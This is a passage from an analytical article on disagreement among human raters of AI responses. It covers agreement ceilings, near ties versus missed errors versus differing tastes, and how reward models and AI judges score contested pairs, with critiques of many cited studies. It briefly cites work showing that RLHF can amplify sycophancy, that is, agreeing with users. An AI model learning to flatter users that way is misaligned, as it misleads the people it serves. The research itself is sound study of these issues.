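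Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, extended this reasoning to reward models. They measure *regret*, the true quality lost when a system picks the response with the highest estimated score. With no assumption about close pairs, cutting the squared error in the scores to an eighth only halves the guaranteed upper limit on regret. If the best response always has a large lead, the limit also falls to an eighth, because the estimated scores can be somewhat wrong and still put that response first.

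They also ran a simulation with about 16,000 training comparisons. In 10% to 80% of these, they replaced the original chance of preferring one response with a number between 40% and 60%, which made the label nearly random. Regret on an untouched test set rose as the share of near-random labels grew.

Luo and colleagues take this as support for filtering out ambiguous pairs. However, they chose which labels to scramble without regard to the true quality gap, so the simulated raters missed a clear winner in many of the scrambled pairs. The simulation therefore shows the harm from raters who miss large differences in quality, not from raters who split on nearly equal responses.

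### Errors that more votes do not fix

Everything so far concerns the majority preference, which can be wrong when raters share a bias. Suppose 60% of the pool prefers the longer of two answers, although the shorter one is better. A single rater picks the better answer 40% of the time, but a majority vote of 65 raters picks it only about 5% of the time.

Pooling across pairs can make this worse. Almost every pair of answers differs in length, so a length bias appears in far more comparisons than most real differences in quality do. By the arithmetic above, a model should learn such a bias quickly and reliably.

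In the second set of simulations by Richie and colleagues, one annotator leaned toward positive labels and the other equally far toward negative ones. The classifier learned a threshold between theirs, which is partly why it outperformed them. If both had leaned the same way, the classifier would have learned that bias.

Raters' overall habits don't by themselves determine what a system will learn to produce. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that raters can prefer answers that agree with the user almost every time while the reward model learns to give those answers lower scores on average. This can happen if, say, 19 out of 20 agreeing answers score moderately well and the twentieth scores extremely badly.

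An agreement rate limits how accurate the raters themselves can be. If each rater is right with probability q and their errors are independent, two raters are both right with probability q². They agree whenever both are right, so their accuracy can't exceed the square root of their agreement rate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves this for a group's average accuracy, on the weaker assumption that one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. At 73% agreement, raters are right at most about 85% of the time on average, and could be right much less often if they share mistakes.

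Xu and colleagues also show that a model's accuracy is at least the rate at which it matches the raters' combined answer, under a stronger assumption. When the combined answer is wrong, the model must be at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. The assumption held in their test, where people and an image-recognition model judged which color or shape was most common in a picture. That model had learned from computer-generated pictures rather than from the people's answers. A reward model learns from raters' votes, so it is likely to repeat their shared mistakes, and a close match with their majority doesn't guarantee that it is accurate.

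### What a wrong choice costs

Leaving shared bias aside, a rough calculation shows which errors matter. Suppose a system follows a single vote on a pair with a quality gap of d. Under Bradley-Terry, the vote picks the worse response with probability 1 / (1 + e^d). If picking the worse response loses d points of quality, then

Expected cost = d / (1 + e^d)

| Quality gap (d) | Chance that one vote is wrong | Expected cost |
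|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 1.3 | 21% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.07 |

At an exact tie, the vote is useless but a mistake does no harm, and mistakes almost never happen at a gap of 4, where they would do a lot of harm. The expected harm peaks at a moderate gap of about 1.3, where the difference matters but only about 78% of raters prefer the better response and two raters agree 66% of the time.

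By this measure, the average loss per pair is 0.04 points on the half-tied dataset and 0.27 on the evenly noisy one, about seven times as much. Yet raters agree 73% of the time on both, and the half-tied dataset has the lower ceiling on label prediction, so a low ceiling can mean that many of the choices hardly matter.

Extra votes are also practical at moderate gaps. Taking the majority of three votes lowers the highest expected loss from 0.28 to 0.18 and moves it to a gap of about 0.85. With 65 votes, the highest expected loss is about 0.04, at a gap of about 0.2. Pooling votes across pairs can have a similar effect without repeated votes on any one pair, provided the model can detect what the better responses have in common.

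The calculation assumes that the score gap equals the value at stake. In practice, the score gap measures how reliably raters notice a difference, and some important differences are hard to notice. Two answers to a medical question might be identical except that one gives a dangerous dose. If only 55% of raters prefer the safe answer, the gap is 0.2 and the formula gives an expected loss of 0.09 points from following one vote. If the error matters as much as a gap of 5, the expected loss is 45% of 5, or 2.25 points, 25 times as high.

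## Studies that had the same pairs judged more than once

Raters agreed equally often on the previous section's two datasets, but following single votes lost about seven times as much quality on the evenly noisy dataset as on the half-tied one. To find out which dataset real data resemble, researchers need at least two votes on each pair and some measure of the quality gap between its responses.

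Public datasets rarely include separate votes from several raters on the same pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which examines disagreement between groups of raters, explains that two public collections of judgments on AI responses can't be used to study it, because PRISM assigned each conversation to one participant and HelpSteer2 published combined scores without identifying the raters. MultiPref is an exception. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them, on a scale that allowed ties. That average doesn't show which pairs they disagreed on.

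### Pairs sorted by the source of the responses

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI reported agreement on summary comparisons by difficulty, using the source of the summaries as a guide to how close they were. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries by the same trained system, and the easiest were between a human-written summary and one by an early system that had only learned to imitate such summaries. Hired labelers matched the researchers' choices between about 65% and 85% of the time. The 65% comes from the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons and the 85% from the most proficient on the easiest, so the range reflects differences in both skill and difficulty.

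On the same two kinds of pair, the researchers agreed with one another about 65% and about 80% of the time. This is a cleaner comparison because skill probably varied less within the team. They agreed 73% of the time when both summaries came from an imitating system. Those summaries also shared a source, but training a system for high scores probably makes its summaries more alike, which would explain why the researchers agreed less often on the trained system's pairs.

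Even the hardest comparisons were far from ties on average. If they all had the same quality gap, 65% agreement would imply a gap of about 1.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, where 77% of raters prefer the same summary. The real gap was probably smaller, because the team left out comparisons in which either person expressed indifference, and those were presumably among the closest.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared long research reports written by six AI systems. Five experts saw three reports at a time and ranked them gold, silver and bronze, with ties allowed. The rankings produced 600 pairs, with two experts judging each. Hwang and colleagues then recalculated the agreement rate for smaller sets of systems:

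| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% |
| The best two | 55.3% |
| The best three | 57.0% |
| The best, the third best and the worst | 64.1% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |

These rates look low partly because a tie counted as a third answer. If one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner, the pair counted as a disagreement.

Agreement rose when the researchers dropped the systems of similar quality, as the models of choice predict. But experts agreed at least as often on the best two systems as on all six. A likely reason is that two systems that are equally good on average can still write reports of very different quality on a particular question, so many pairs from similar systems may not be close in quality.

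The increase is also based on few comparisons. If the six systems appeared equally often, each combination of two systems made up about 40 of the 600 pairs, and the rate for each combination has a margin of error of around 15 percentage points. The 18-point difference between the best two systems and the most distant two could partly be due to chance.

Agreement was lowest for fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. The stories in each pair answered the same prompt, but one came from a model trained to reason at length before answering (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from a model by the same company without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). The students chose which story they preferred overall and which did better on each of five qualities, such as empathy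 and narrative complexity. Alpha averaged 0.070 across the six questions. On overall preference it was 0.038, and two readers agreed 51.9% of the time.

An earlier study using the same five qualities found much more consistency. Its 97 stories included human writing from Reddit and the work of several weak models from 2023, so they probably varied more in quality. The reliability of an average over five readers, in the same sense as an exam's reliability, was 0.60 in the earlier study and about 0.27 in the new one. This looks like restriction of range, as with the university's second exam. But the earlier readers rated single stories from 1 to 5, while the new ones had to choose between two, so the smaller range of quality may explain only part of the drop.

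A pair of stories can also be a near tie on one quality and have a fairly clear winner on another. Readers agreed 59.2% of the time about which story had more empathy, but only 52.1% of the time about which had more narrative complexity.

### When the votes also define the gap

The fiction study attributes its low agreement to small differences in quality between closely matched models. That may be right, but the study did not measure quality separately from the readers' choices, and differences in taste among readers could have lowered alpha just as much.

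Sorting pairs by how the raters voted is more clearly circular. Suppose three raters flip a coin on every pair. They will be unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and split 2–1 on the rest. If a researcher calls the unanimous pairs "clear" and the others "close", the agreement rate will be 100% on the clear pairs and 33% on the close ones, even though no response was better than any other. Two new raters flipping coins would reveal the mistake, because they would agree half the time on both groups.

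The same problem affects a claim about the stories. All seven readers preferred the same story in three of the 60 pairs, which the study takes as a sign that readers agree when the difference is clear. But seven people flipping coins would be unanimous on about one pair in 60, so three unanimous pairs are weak evidence. The readers' comments are slightly stronger evidence. On one of these pairs, for instance, a reader complained that the losing story took too long to get to the prompt.

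In the study of research reports, the experts' own votes decided which systems counted as best and worst. The circularity is milder here because the ranking combined hundreds of comparisons, so the votes on any one pair had little influence on it. Hwang and colleagues also scored the reports with an automated benchmark that didn't use the experts' votes. It ranked the same systems first and last as the experts did, so the researchers could have chosen the most distant pair without the votes. They couldn't have chosen the close systems that way, because the experts ranked those first, second and third, while the benchmark ranked them first, third and fifth.

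The summarization project largely avoids circularity because the team knew where each summary came from before anyone voted. Some could remain if the team decided which comparisons were "most difficult" after seeing where agreement was lowest.

### Gaps measured by separate ratings

A better method is to have one group of people rate the responses one at a time and another group compare them. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) did something close to this with short, human-written arguments on controversial topics. Ten annotators read each argument and said whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stood in a speech. The researchers turned these answers into two scores from 0 to 1. One was an average that gave more weight to more reliable annotators. The other came from MACE, a statistical model that estimates the probability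 that an argument is good.

For each scoring method, the researchers sorted pairs of arguments into four groups by the difference between the two arguments' scores and drew 150 pairs from each group. Seven annotators from the same pool of crowdworkers then chose the better argument in each pair. The researchers discarded pairs with a 4–3 vote because fewer than 70% of the annotators agreed. They then counted how often the majority chose the higher-scoring argument in the remaining pairs.

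| Difference in score | 4–3 splits (weighted average) | Majority chose higher score (weighted average) | 4–3 splits (MACE) | Majority chose higher score (MACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 15% | 66% | 15% | 64% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 13% | 74% | 23% | 77% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 6% | 90% | 14% | 81% |
| Above 0.75 | 3% | 100% | 13% | 88% |

As the gap widened, 4–3 splits fell from 15% to 3% with the weighted average but didn't decline steadily with MACE. MACE pushes most scores toward 0 or 1, so a large difference in its scores doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in quality. Nearly 20% of all possible pairs fell into the group with the widest gap under MACE, compared with less than 1% under the weighted average.

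The 15% rate of 4–3 splits in the narrowest group is surprisingly low. Seven people flipping coins would split 4–3 about 55% of the time, so most of these pairs can't have been near ties. Annotators usually had a clear favorite, and in about a third of those cases they favored the argument with the lower score.

Noisy scores probably explain this. When Gretz and colleagues split each argument's ten annotators into two groups of five, the two groups' scores correlated at only about 0.4. Two arguments with nearly equal scores could therefore differ a good deal in quality. Measuring the gap with separate ratings removes the circularity, but noisy ratings make agreement look less dependent on the gap than it is.

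The pairs that the two scoring methods ranked in opposite orders also support this reading. They made up about 20% of all pairs, and such a disagreement is more likely when two arguments really are close. In a sample of 850 of these pairs, annotators split 4–3 on 27%, nearly twice the rate in the narrowest group.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) had eight people judge which of two captions fit an image better. In many of the pairs, the captions had received very different ratings earlier. In one pair, the ratings were 1.5 and 3.75, and seven of the eight people chose the higher-rated caption. On average, two raters agreed 95% of the time, and the majority always chose the caption with the higher earlier rating. The study shows that raters can agree almost perfectly when the differences are large enough, but it has no comparable result for narrow gaps.

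An AI judge can also measure the gap between two responses without human votes. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. An automated judge scored each attempt, and people compared attempts in pairs. When the judge's scores were less than 2 points apart, people chose the attempt it scored higher 46.7% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 58.2% for gaps of 2 to 5 points, 70.2% for gaps of 5 to 10, and 87.0% for larger gaps.

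These figures measure agreement between a judge and a person, so they don't show how often two people would agree at each gap. Two people agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person judged, but 154 pairs are too few to break down reliably by gap. When the judge saw a large gap, its choice matched the person's 87% of the time. That could not have happened if people had chosen at random, so they must have agreed with one another on most of those pairs.

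*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that people comparing arguments for persuasiveness agreed about as often when the gap between the arguments was small as when it was large. The researchers measured the gap using Bradley-Terry scores, which they calculated from a language model's comparisons. People agreed 58.4% of the time when the gap was small, 51.5% when it was medium and 58.3% when it was large.

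This is the clearest counterexample among these studies, but the reported correlations and significance levels imply that it had only about 50 pairs, of which only about 16 had a large gap. The language model's judgments may also have reflected qualities that people didn't find persuasive. Its choice matched the human majority's 72% of the time, so it was useful for predicting which argument people would prefer, but it may have been a poor guide to how strongly they would prefer it. Human agreement was only 56% overall, so people may have seen little difference between arguments that the model judged to be far apart.

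### Stated confidence and hesitation

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI assistants should use what they remember about a user, asked people whether one response was "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or whether the two were about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices first marked "slightly better" were less consistent than those marked "much better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices.

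Participants rated the strength of their preference before they made the second choice, so the second choice couldn't influence the rating. However, this measures only how consistently each person repeats their own choice. Someone with a strong but unusual taste could say "much better" and repeat the choice every time, even though most other raters disagreed.

How a person reads may also reveal uncertainty that their label doesn't record. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 response pairs so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The software recorded what they read and in what order. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.25.

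Raters who disagreed with each other were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses. They also took slightly longer, averaging 338 milliseconds per word versus 315 for raters who agreed. De Langis and colleagues interpret the back-and-forth as indecision. If they are right, it indicates that two responses are close without relying on other raters' votes, which helps avoid circularity. But the differences were small, and people may also hesitate because a response is confusing or they are careful readers.

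Rereading in general was more common among raters who agreed. The two findings are compatible because people reread for different reasons. Some return once to confirm a choice, and others move back and forth because neither response seems better. Of the raters who reread anything, 74% finished on the response they chose, apparently as a last check.

The researchers expected people to reread more when the two responses were similar in meaning, but found no relationship. Responses that are similar in meaning can still differ in quality, like the two medical answers that differed only in the dose. A researcher who identified near ties by comparing the wording would wrongly count that pair as one.

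### How much disagreement falls on close pairs

Even if raters disagree more often on close pairs, most disagreement could still fall on clear ones, because clear pairs may be much more common. The ceiling argument depends on the total, and few studies report it. The counts in *ReFigBench* allow an estimate for mismatches between its automated judge and people:

| Gap in the judge's scores | Share of comparisons | Share of mismatches |
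|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 points | 10% | 20% |
| 2 to 5 points | 20% | 31% |
| 5 to 10 points | 27% | 29% |
| 10 points or more | 42% | 20% |

Pairs with a gap of less than 5 points make up about 31% of the comparisons but account for half of the mismatches. Another fifth of the mismatches come from pairs the judge considered at least 10 points apart, where either the judge or the person presumably missed something or valued something different. This pattern falls between those of the half-tied dataset and the evenly noisy one.

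The table leaves out the 1,280 of 4,270 human judgments in which the person didn't clearly prefer either figure. If most of these were about close pairs, close pairs caused more of the uncertainty than the table shows.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of AI responses, with two people on each pair. The annotators could choose either response or neither, and they said whether their choice was a little better or much better. The two annotators gave the same answer on 59% of pairs. On another 22%, one had a preference and the other did not. On the remaining 19%, they chose different responses.

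Their strength ratings divide that 19% further. The two people chose opposite responses and at least one called the difference large on about 13% of all pairs, while on about 6% they chose opposite responses but both called the difference small. Strong opposition therefore made up about a third of all disagreement. The rest was milder, although it includes some pairs on which one person saw no difference and the other saw a large one. These proportions are based on the disagreeing annotators' own ratings, so they don't show how other people would have judged the same pairs.

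The annotators also rated each response on its own, in a separate session. The items that caused the most disagreement in each session overlapped by only about 25%. If some pairs were inherently close, the overlap should have been much higher. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends more on how researchers set the task than on the items.

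That conclusion may be too strong, because two votes are weak evidence of how divided a larger pool would be. On an exact tie, two people forced to choose would agree half the time by chance, so they could disagree about a pair in one session and agree about it in the next. But the low overlap makes it unlikely that firm differences in taste caused most of the strong disagreement. The same two people judged the same responses in both sessions, so such differences should usually have appeared twice.

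The experts who ranked research reports may have disagreed in similar proportions. Hwang and colleagues write that agreement would rise from 55.0% to 82.9% if they gave half credit when only one expert declared a tie. That can't be right, since half credit on every disagreement would raise agreement only to 77.5%. The 82.9% figure would be possible with full credit. In that case, only one expert declared a tie on about 28% of pairs, and the two chose opposite winners on about 17%, close to the 19% among the graduate students.

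## Whether a split vote means equal quality, a missed difference or different tastes

When two raters choose opposite responses, both may be guessing, one may have noticed an error the other missed, or they may want different things from an answer. Each case has different implications for the ceiling argument, but the votes look the same.

If raters split because the responses are equally good, there is nothing to learn from the pair, and a model is no worse for failing to predict the vote. If raters overlook a real difference, there is something to learn, but a model can't learn it well from their votes. The argument that human judgment limits what a model can learn is strongest in this case, although other raters, or the same raters with more time or information, might notice the difference. If raters want different things, their votes are informative, but a reward model that gives each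 response a single score can't represent their different preferences. That limit comes from the model's design, and a model that took into account who was asking could exceed it.

Two summaries that Stiennon and colleagues print as a random example show how errors could produce an even vote. In the original Reddit post, a vet's assistant whose dogs have fleas says that only one treatment, Comfortis, has worked. One summary says that fleas are becoming resistant to Comfortis too, and the other says that nothing has worked. Both are wrong, so a rater who notices only one error will choose the summary with the other. A large group could easily split evenly this way, and the split wouldn't show that the two errors were equally serious.

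### What repeat votes and a tie option reveal

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove that anonymous, forced-choice votes reveal only the raters' average *lean* on a pair of responses. A rater's lean ranges from −1 for someone who always picks B to +1 for someone who always picks A. An average of zero could come from raters who are all torn between the responses, from raters who see no difference and pick at random because they must choose, or from two equal groups with firm and opposite preferences. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't distinguish these cases, because all three produce an even split.

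Asking the same raters again does help. The variance of the raters' leans measures *stable disagreement*, the part that comes from lasting differences between people. It follows from two rates that a researcher can observe:

Disagreement between two raters − disagreement of a rater with their own earlier vote = stable disagreement / 2

Letting raters declare a tie then shows how many of them have no preference.

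Suppose 30 raters out of 100 always choose A, 30 always choose B, and 40 see no difference. If forced to choose, the 40 divide about evenly, so the vote is 50–50 and two raters drawn at random disagree half the time. If everyone votes again, the 60 firm raters keep their answers and the other 40 change theirs half the time, so 20% of all answers change. The gap between 50% and 20% is 30 points, so stable disagreement is 0.6. If a tie option were available, 40% of raters would use it. The table compares this group with the three simpler ones.

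| Raters behind a 50–50 vote | Two raters disagree | A rater changes their answer | Stable disagreement | Declare a tie if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All torn between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| All see no difference | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Half firmly for each | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 30 firm for A, 30 firm for B, 40 see no difference | 50% | 20% | 0.6 | 40% |

Saravanan and colleagues link these patterns to three actions: averaging out the noise, personalizing the answer, or asking the user for more information. In simulations, a rule that used only forced votes chose the right action about as often as random guessing would. Only a rule that also used repeat votes and a tie option chose it reliably. All the data were generated from the same mathematical model as the proofs, so the simulations check the calculations but not whether people behave this way.

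Real raters could depart from the model in at least two ways. A rater who remembers an answer chosen at random and repeats it will seem to have a firm preference. The model also assumes that raters with no preference are equally likely to pick either response. If they tend to pick the longer one instead, the vote will favor it even though no rater prefers it.

Even under ideal conditions, repeat votes and a tie option can't distinguish equal quality from a difference that everyone misses. If no rater notices that one of two medical answers gives a dangerous dose, they will switch their votes between repeats or declare a tie, as they would if both answers were safe. Stable disagreement can also look like a difference in taste when some raters have missed an error. Raters who know the correct dose will choose the safe answer every time, while others may consistently choose the dangerous one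 because it reads better.

Few studies have the data to apply the formula to AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants judged pairs a second time. They chose the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first marked it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had marked it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance with so few comparisons. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so there was no second rater for the same pairs.

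*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured both how consistent raters were with themselves and how much they agreed with each other, though the raters judged how similar two responses were rather than which was better. Their ratings were highly stable when they saw a pair again after a delay with the order reversed. But agreement between raters was low, with an alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity. They agreed more about similarity of form (0.606) than about similarity of meaning (0.329). Lasting differences in judgment would produce this pattern of high consistency within each rater and low agreement between raters.

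### Whether discussion uncovers facts or produces conformity

If raters split because some of them missed something, they should agree more often after comparing notes. The researchers on the OpenAI summarization project did, reaching about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed. Taken at face value, this means almost all of their disagreement was resolvable.

However, Stiennon and colleagues had no outside check of who was right. Discussion could have revealed an error that one researcher had missed, but one researcher could also have given way to the other. Or they could have settled a question of definition, such as whether omitting something from a summary is worse than getting something wrong. They would then agree more often even though neither had missed anything.

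The project's procedure for hired labelers suggests that people miss real differences. Labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they read the post. The team found that this exposed ambiguities that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, presumably because someone who already knows the story fills in the gaps without realizing it.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of a difference that is easy to miss. One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". According to another, the second premise does, because calling all her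 beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs as well. The first critique fails because the first premise only reports what someone believes, but the two critiques begin with the same words and sound equally reasonable. On a scale from 0 to 1, three experts gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and gave the second 0.95, 1 and 1. The AI model Claude Opus 4 missed the flaw in the first critique and rated its strength at 0.9.

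Cooper and colleagues discuss their ratings when they differ widely. An expert who learns that they missed something may add a new rating and explain the change, but the original rating stays on record. Readers can then check whether the expert was persuaded by an argument or simply deferred to others.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, designed a discussion process that reduces the pressure to conform. Crowdworkers decided whether texts were sarcastic or whether they stated a particular relation, such as one between a person and a place. Groups of three, each with one dissenter, then exchanged written arguments under pseudonyms. Each worker gave a final answer without seeing the others', and could also call the case "irresolvable". The relation task had known correct answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement.

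They conclude that discussion can make answers more accurate, which conformity alone would not explain. Whether a group resolved a case depended on how much its members disagreed at first, their reasons, and how much and how well they discussed it. Workers could explain a disagreement with options including "Important Details", for facts that others could easily miss, and "Subjective Case", for personal taste. The distinction also matters for response pairs, because pointing out a detail can settle a disagreement about facts but not one about taste.

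Advice can also lead raters to the same wrong answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a yes-or-no question about a financial trade that three unassisted raters correctly answered "no". Three others, who saw an AI system's reasons for each answer, all chose "yes", though with less confidence on average than the first three. This example was chosen because the assisted raters did worse, so it doesn't show how often that happens. But the raters in each group agreed unanimously, so the agreement rate couldn't show which group was right.

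Researchers can test whether raters copy advice by planting mistakes in it. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos on their own and then again with an AI judge's scores, some of which the researchers had replaced with deliberate errors. Accepting a planted score suggests that an expert copied the advice without checking it. A similar test would work for discussions between raters if one participant argued for a known mistake.

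In expert reviews from 2026, discussion also resolved most large splits. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians scored the severity of passages in AI reasoning and discussed those where their scores differed by more than a point. They agreed on a shared score for most of these and kept separate scores for a few. Some discussions revealed situations the rating guide didn't cover, so the team updated it. At least part of the disagreement therefore came from the instructions rather than missed facts.

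Even when a split is resolved, the difference behind it may not be important. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) had a senior blood specialist review disagreements about cancer patients' records. The review categories included slips that would not change a clinical decision, conflicts that would lead to different care, and cases where both answers are correct but one is more detailed. Sorting disagreements about response pairs in the same way would show how many of the missed differences matter.

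### Raters who want different things

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of responses on which raters disagreed and at least one felt strongly. They used MultiPref, which has four judgments per pair, and released the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. For HelpSteer2, they counted a preference as strong if a rater's scores for the two responses differed by two or more points. Such disagreements occurred on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

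On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least one rater strongly preferred response A and at least one strongly preferred response B. These pairs make up 28% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 63% in HelpSteer2.

To find out why raters disagreed, three of the researchers read samples of diverging pairs and assigned one or more causes to each pair.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
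|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53. In another, the user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response describes what such a server does, and the other plays along and shows a command prompt. Neither response in either pair is wrong, and people would understandably disagree about which is better.

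Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their examples make this plausible, but their method can't establish it. They inferred the causes from the responses and did not classify pairs on which raters agreed. Responses often differ in length, so a difference in length on a contested pair may not have affected the votes. Their list of causes also has no category for responses of nearly equal quality, so a near tie would have been classified under length or format. The errors category, at 14% and 24%, includes pairs on which some raters missed a mistake.

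*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) has a similar gap. It divides disagreement into noise, which clearer instructions or more careful work would generally remove, and signal, which comes from raters' beliefs and experience. A near tie fits neither category, since raters can split on it without making a mistake or holding different values.

Asking raters for their reasons could provide better evidence. De Langis and colleagues recorded whether raters chose a response because it was more helpful, more accurate, more concise or less harmful. The link between these reasons and agreement between raters narrowly missed statistical significance, so it only weakly supports the idea that raters split because they apply different criteria.

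Experts can also differ consistently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts rated AI responses on a five-point scale, and the most lenient expert's average was more than half a point above the strictest expert's. Strictness alone wouldn't split a vote, because a rater who marks every response half a point lower still prefers the same one in each pair. But the strictest expert also gave 92% of responses a 2 for how well they set boundaries, while the most lenient used 3, 4 and 5. When comparing two responses, the strictest expert would rarely see a difference in boundaries and would have to choose based on other qualities.

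### How reward models score contested pairs

A reward model that matched the votes exactly would give similar scores to two responses that divide raters evenly, but the models Zhang and colleagues tested usually scored one response clearly higher. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when there were strong preferences on both sides, and 0.86 when most raters saw a tie. The gap for strongly contested pairs was therefore closer to the gap for clear wins than to the gap for ties.

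A language model judging MultiPref pairs declared a winner on 76% of those where raters strongly disagreed, about as often as on pairs where they agreed on a winner (73%) and much more often than on pairs they agreed were tied (43%).

This is a problem when developers use such judges to compare systems. The researchers examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests. On 21 of them, one system complied and another refused, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. On six ambiguous requests, one system asked the user what they meant, and it lost five of the six comparisons. A developer might have good reasons for making a system refuse or ask for clarification, but the benchmark would count either choice as lower quality.

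Models can still learn some of this information, though. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to predict a range of ratings for each response instead of a single score. They tested whether models could distinguish pairs on which raters strongly disagreed from pairs on which they agreed, using a measure where 0.5 is chance. The ordinary reward models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and the new ones between 0.58 and 0.65. The new version trained on both datasets was as good as the ordinary models at predicting which response people preferred. However, identifying a contested pair doesn't show which users want which response.

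### Near-identical responses and prompts with several good answers

If near ties were the main problem for reward models, the models should do worst on responses that are nearly the same. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond the Binary* with 150 pairs of responses from six datasets. Three annotators judged whether each prompt had one correct answer or several, and whether the two responses were distinguishable or just paraphrases of each other. The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers compared the average estimate with a reward model's predictions.

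| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Correlation with estimated preference | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.163 |
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.263 |
| Distinguishable responses | 124 | 0.640 | 0.244 |
| Paraphrases | 26 | 0.631 | 0.176 |

The model did clearly worse when a prompt had several correct answers. On paraphrases, its correlation with preferences was about the same as on distinguishable responses, and its average error was smaller. The paper's summary says reward models correlate weakly with preferences in both difficult categories, but these results support that only for prompts with several correct answers.

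Some of that difference comes from the choice of datasets. Prompts with several correct answers came more often from the two datasets that the model hadn't trained on, where it did worse overall. On the datasets it had trained on, the gap in correlation shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14. The result for paraphrases is also uncertain, because with only 26 pairs the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. And the annotators were guessing how other people would vote, which may be harder for matters of taste.

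In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected many more votes per pair, with 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They compared scores from language models, reward models and AI judges with the average human preference. The scores matched human preferences less well on pairs that many raters considered similar in quality, and on pairs where disagreement was high.

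Analyzing these as separate sets seems to distinguish near ties from clashes of taste, but the main measure of disagreement blurs the distinction:

Disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + half of the tie votes) / all votes

The result is 0.5 whether every rater declares a tie or half the raters prefer each response, so a pair that everyone considers a tie can count as highly contested. The two sets also share at least a fifth of all the pairs, because even the narrowest version of each contains 60% of them.

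Both sets also restrict the range of preferences by leaving out many of the pairs on which people clearly favored one response. This would lower the correlation even if the models' errors stayed the same size. Jiang and colleagues report similar results with other ways of choosing the sets, but any method that selects weak average preferences will have this effect. The finding shows that models are less useful guides when the average preference is weak, but not whether the raters were indifferent or had opposing preferences.

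On some pairs, the 25 raters' votes spread almost evenly across all the options, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. This suggests that the same pair can be a near tie for some people and an easy choice for others, rather than a tie for everyone or a split between two groups with strong opposing preferences.

### How much disagreement near ties can explain

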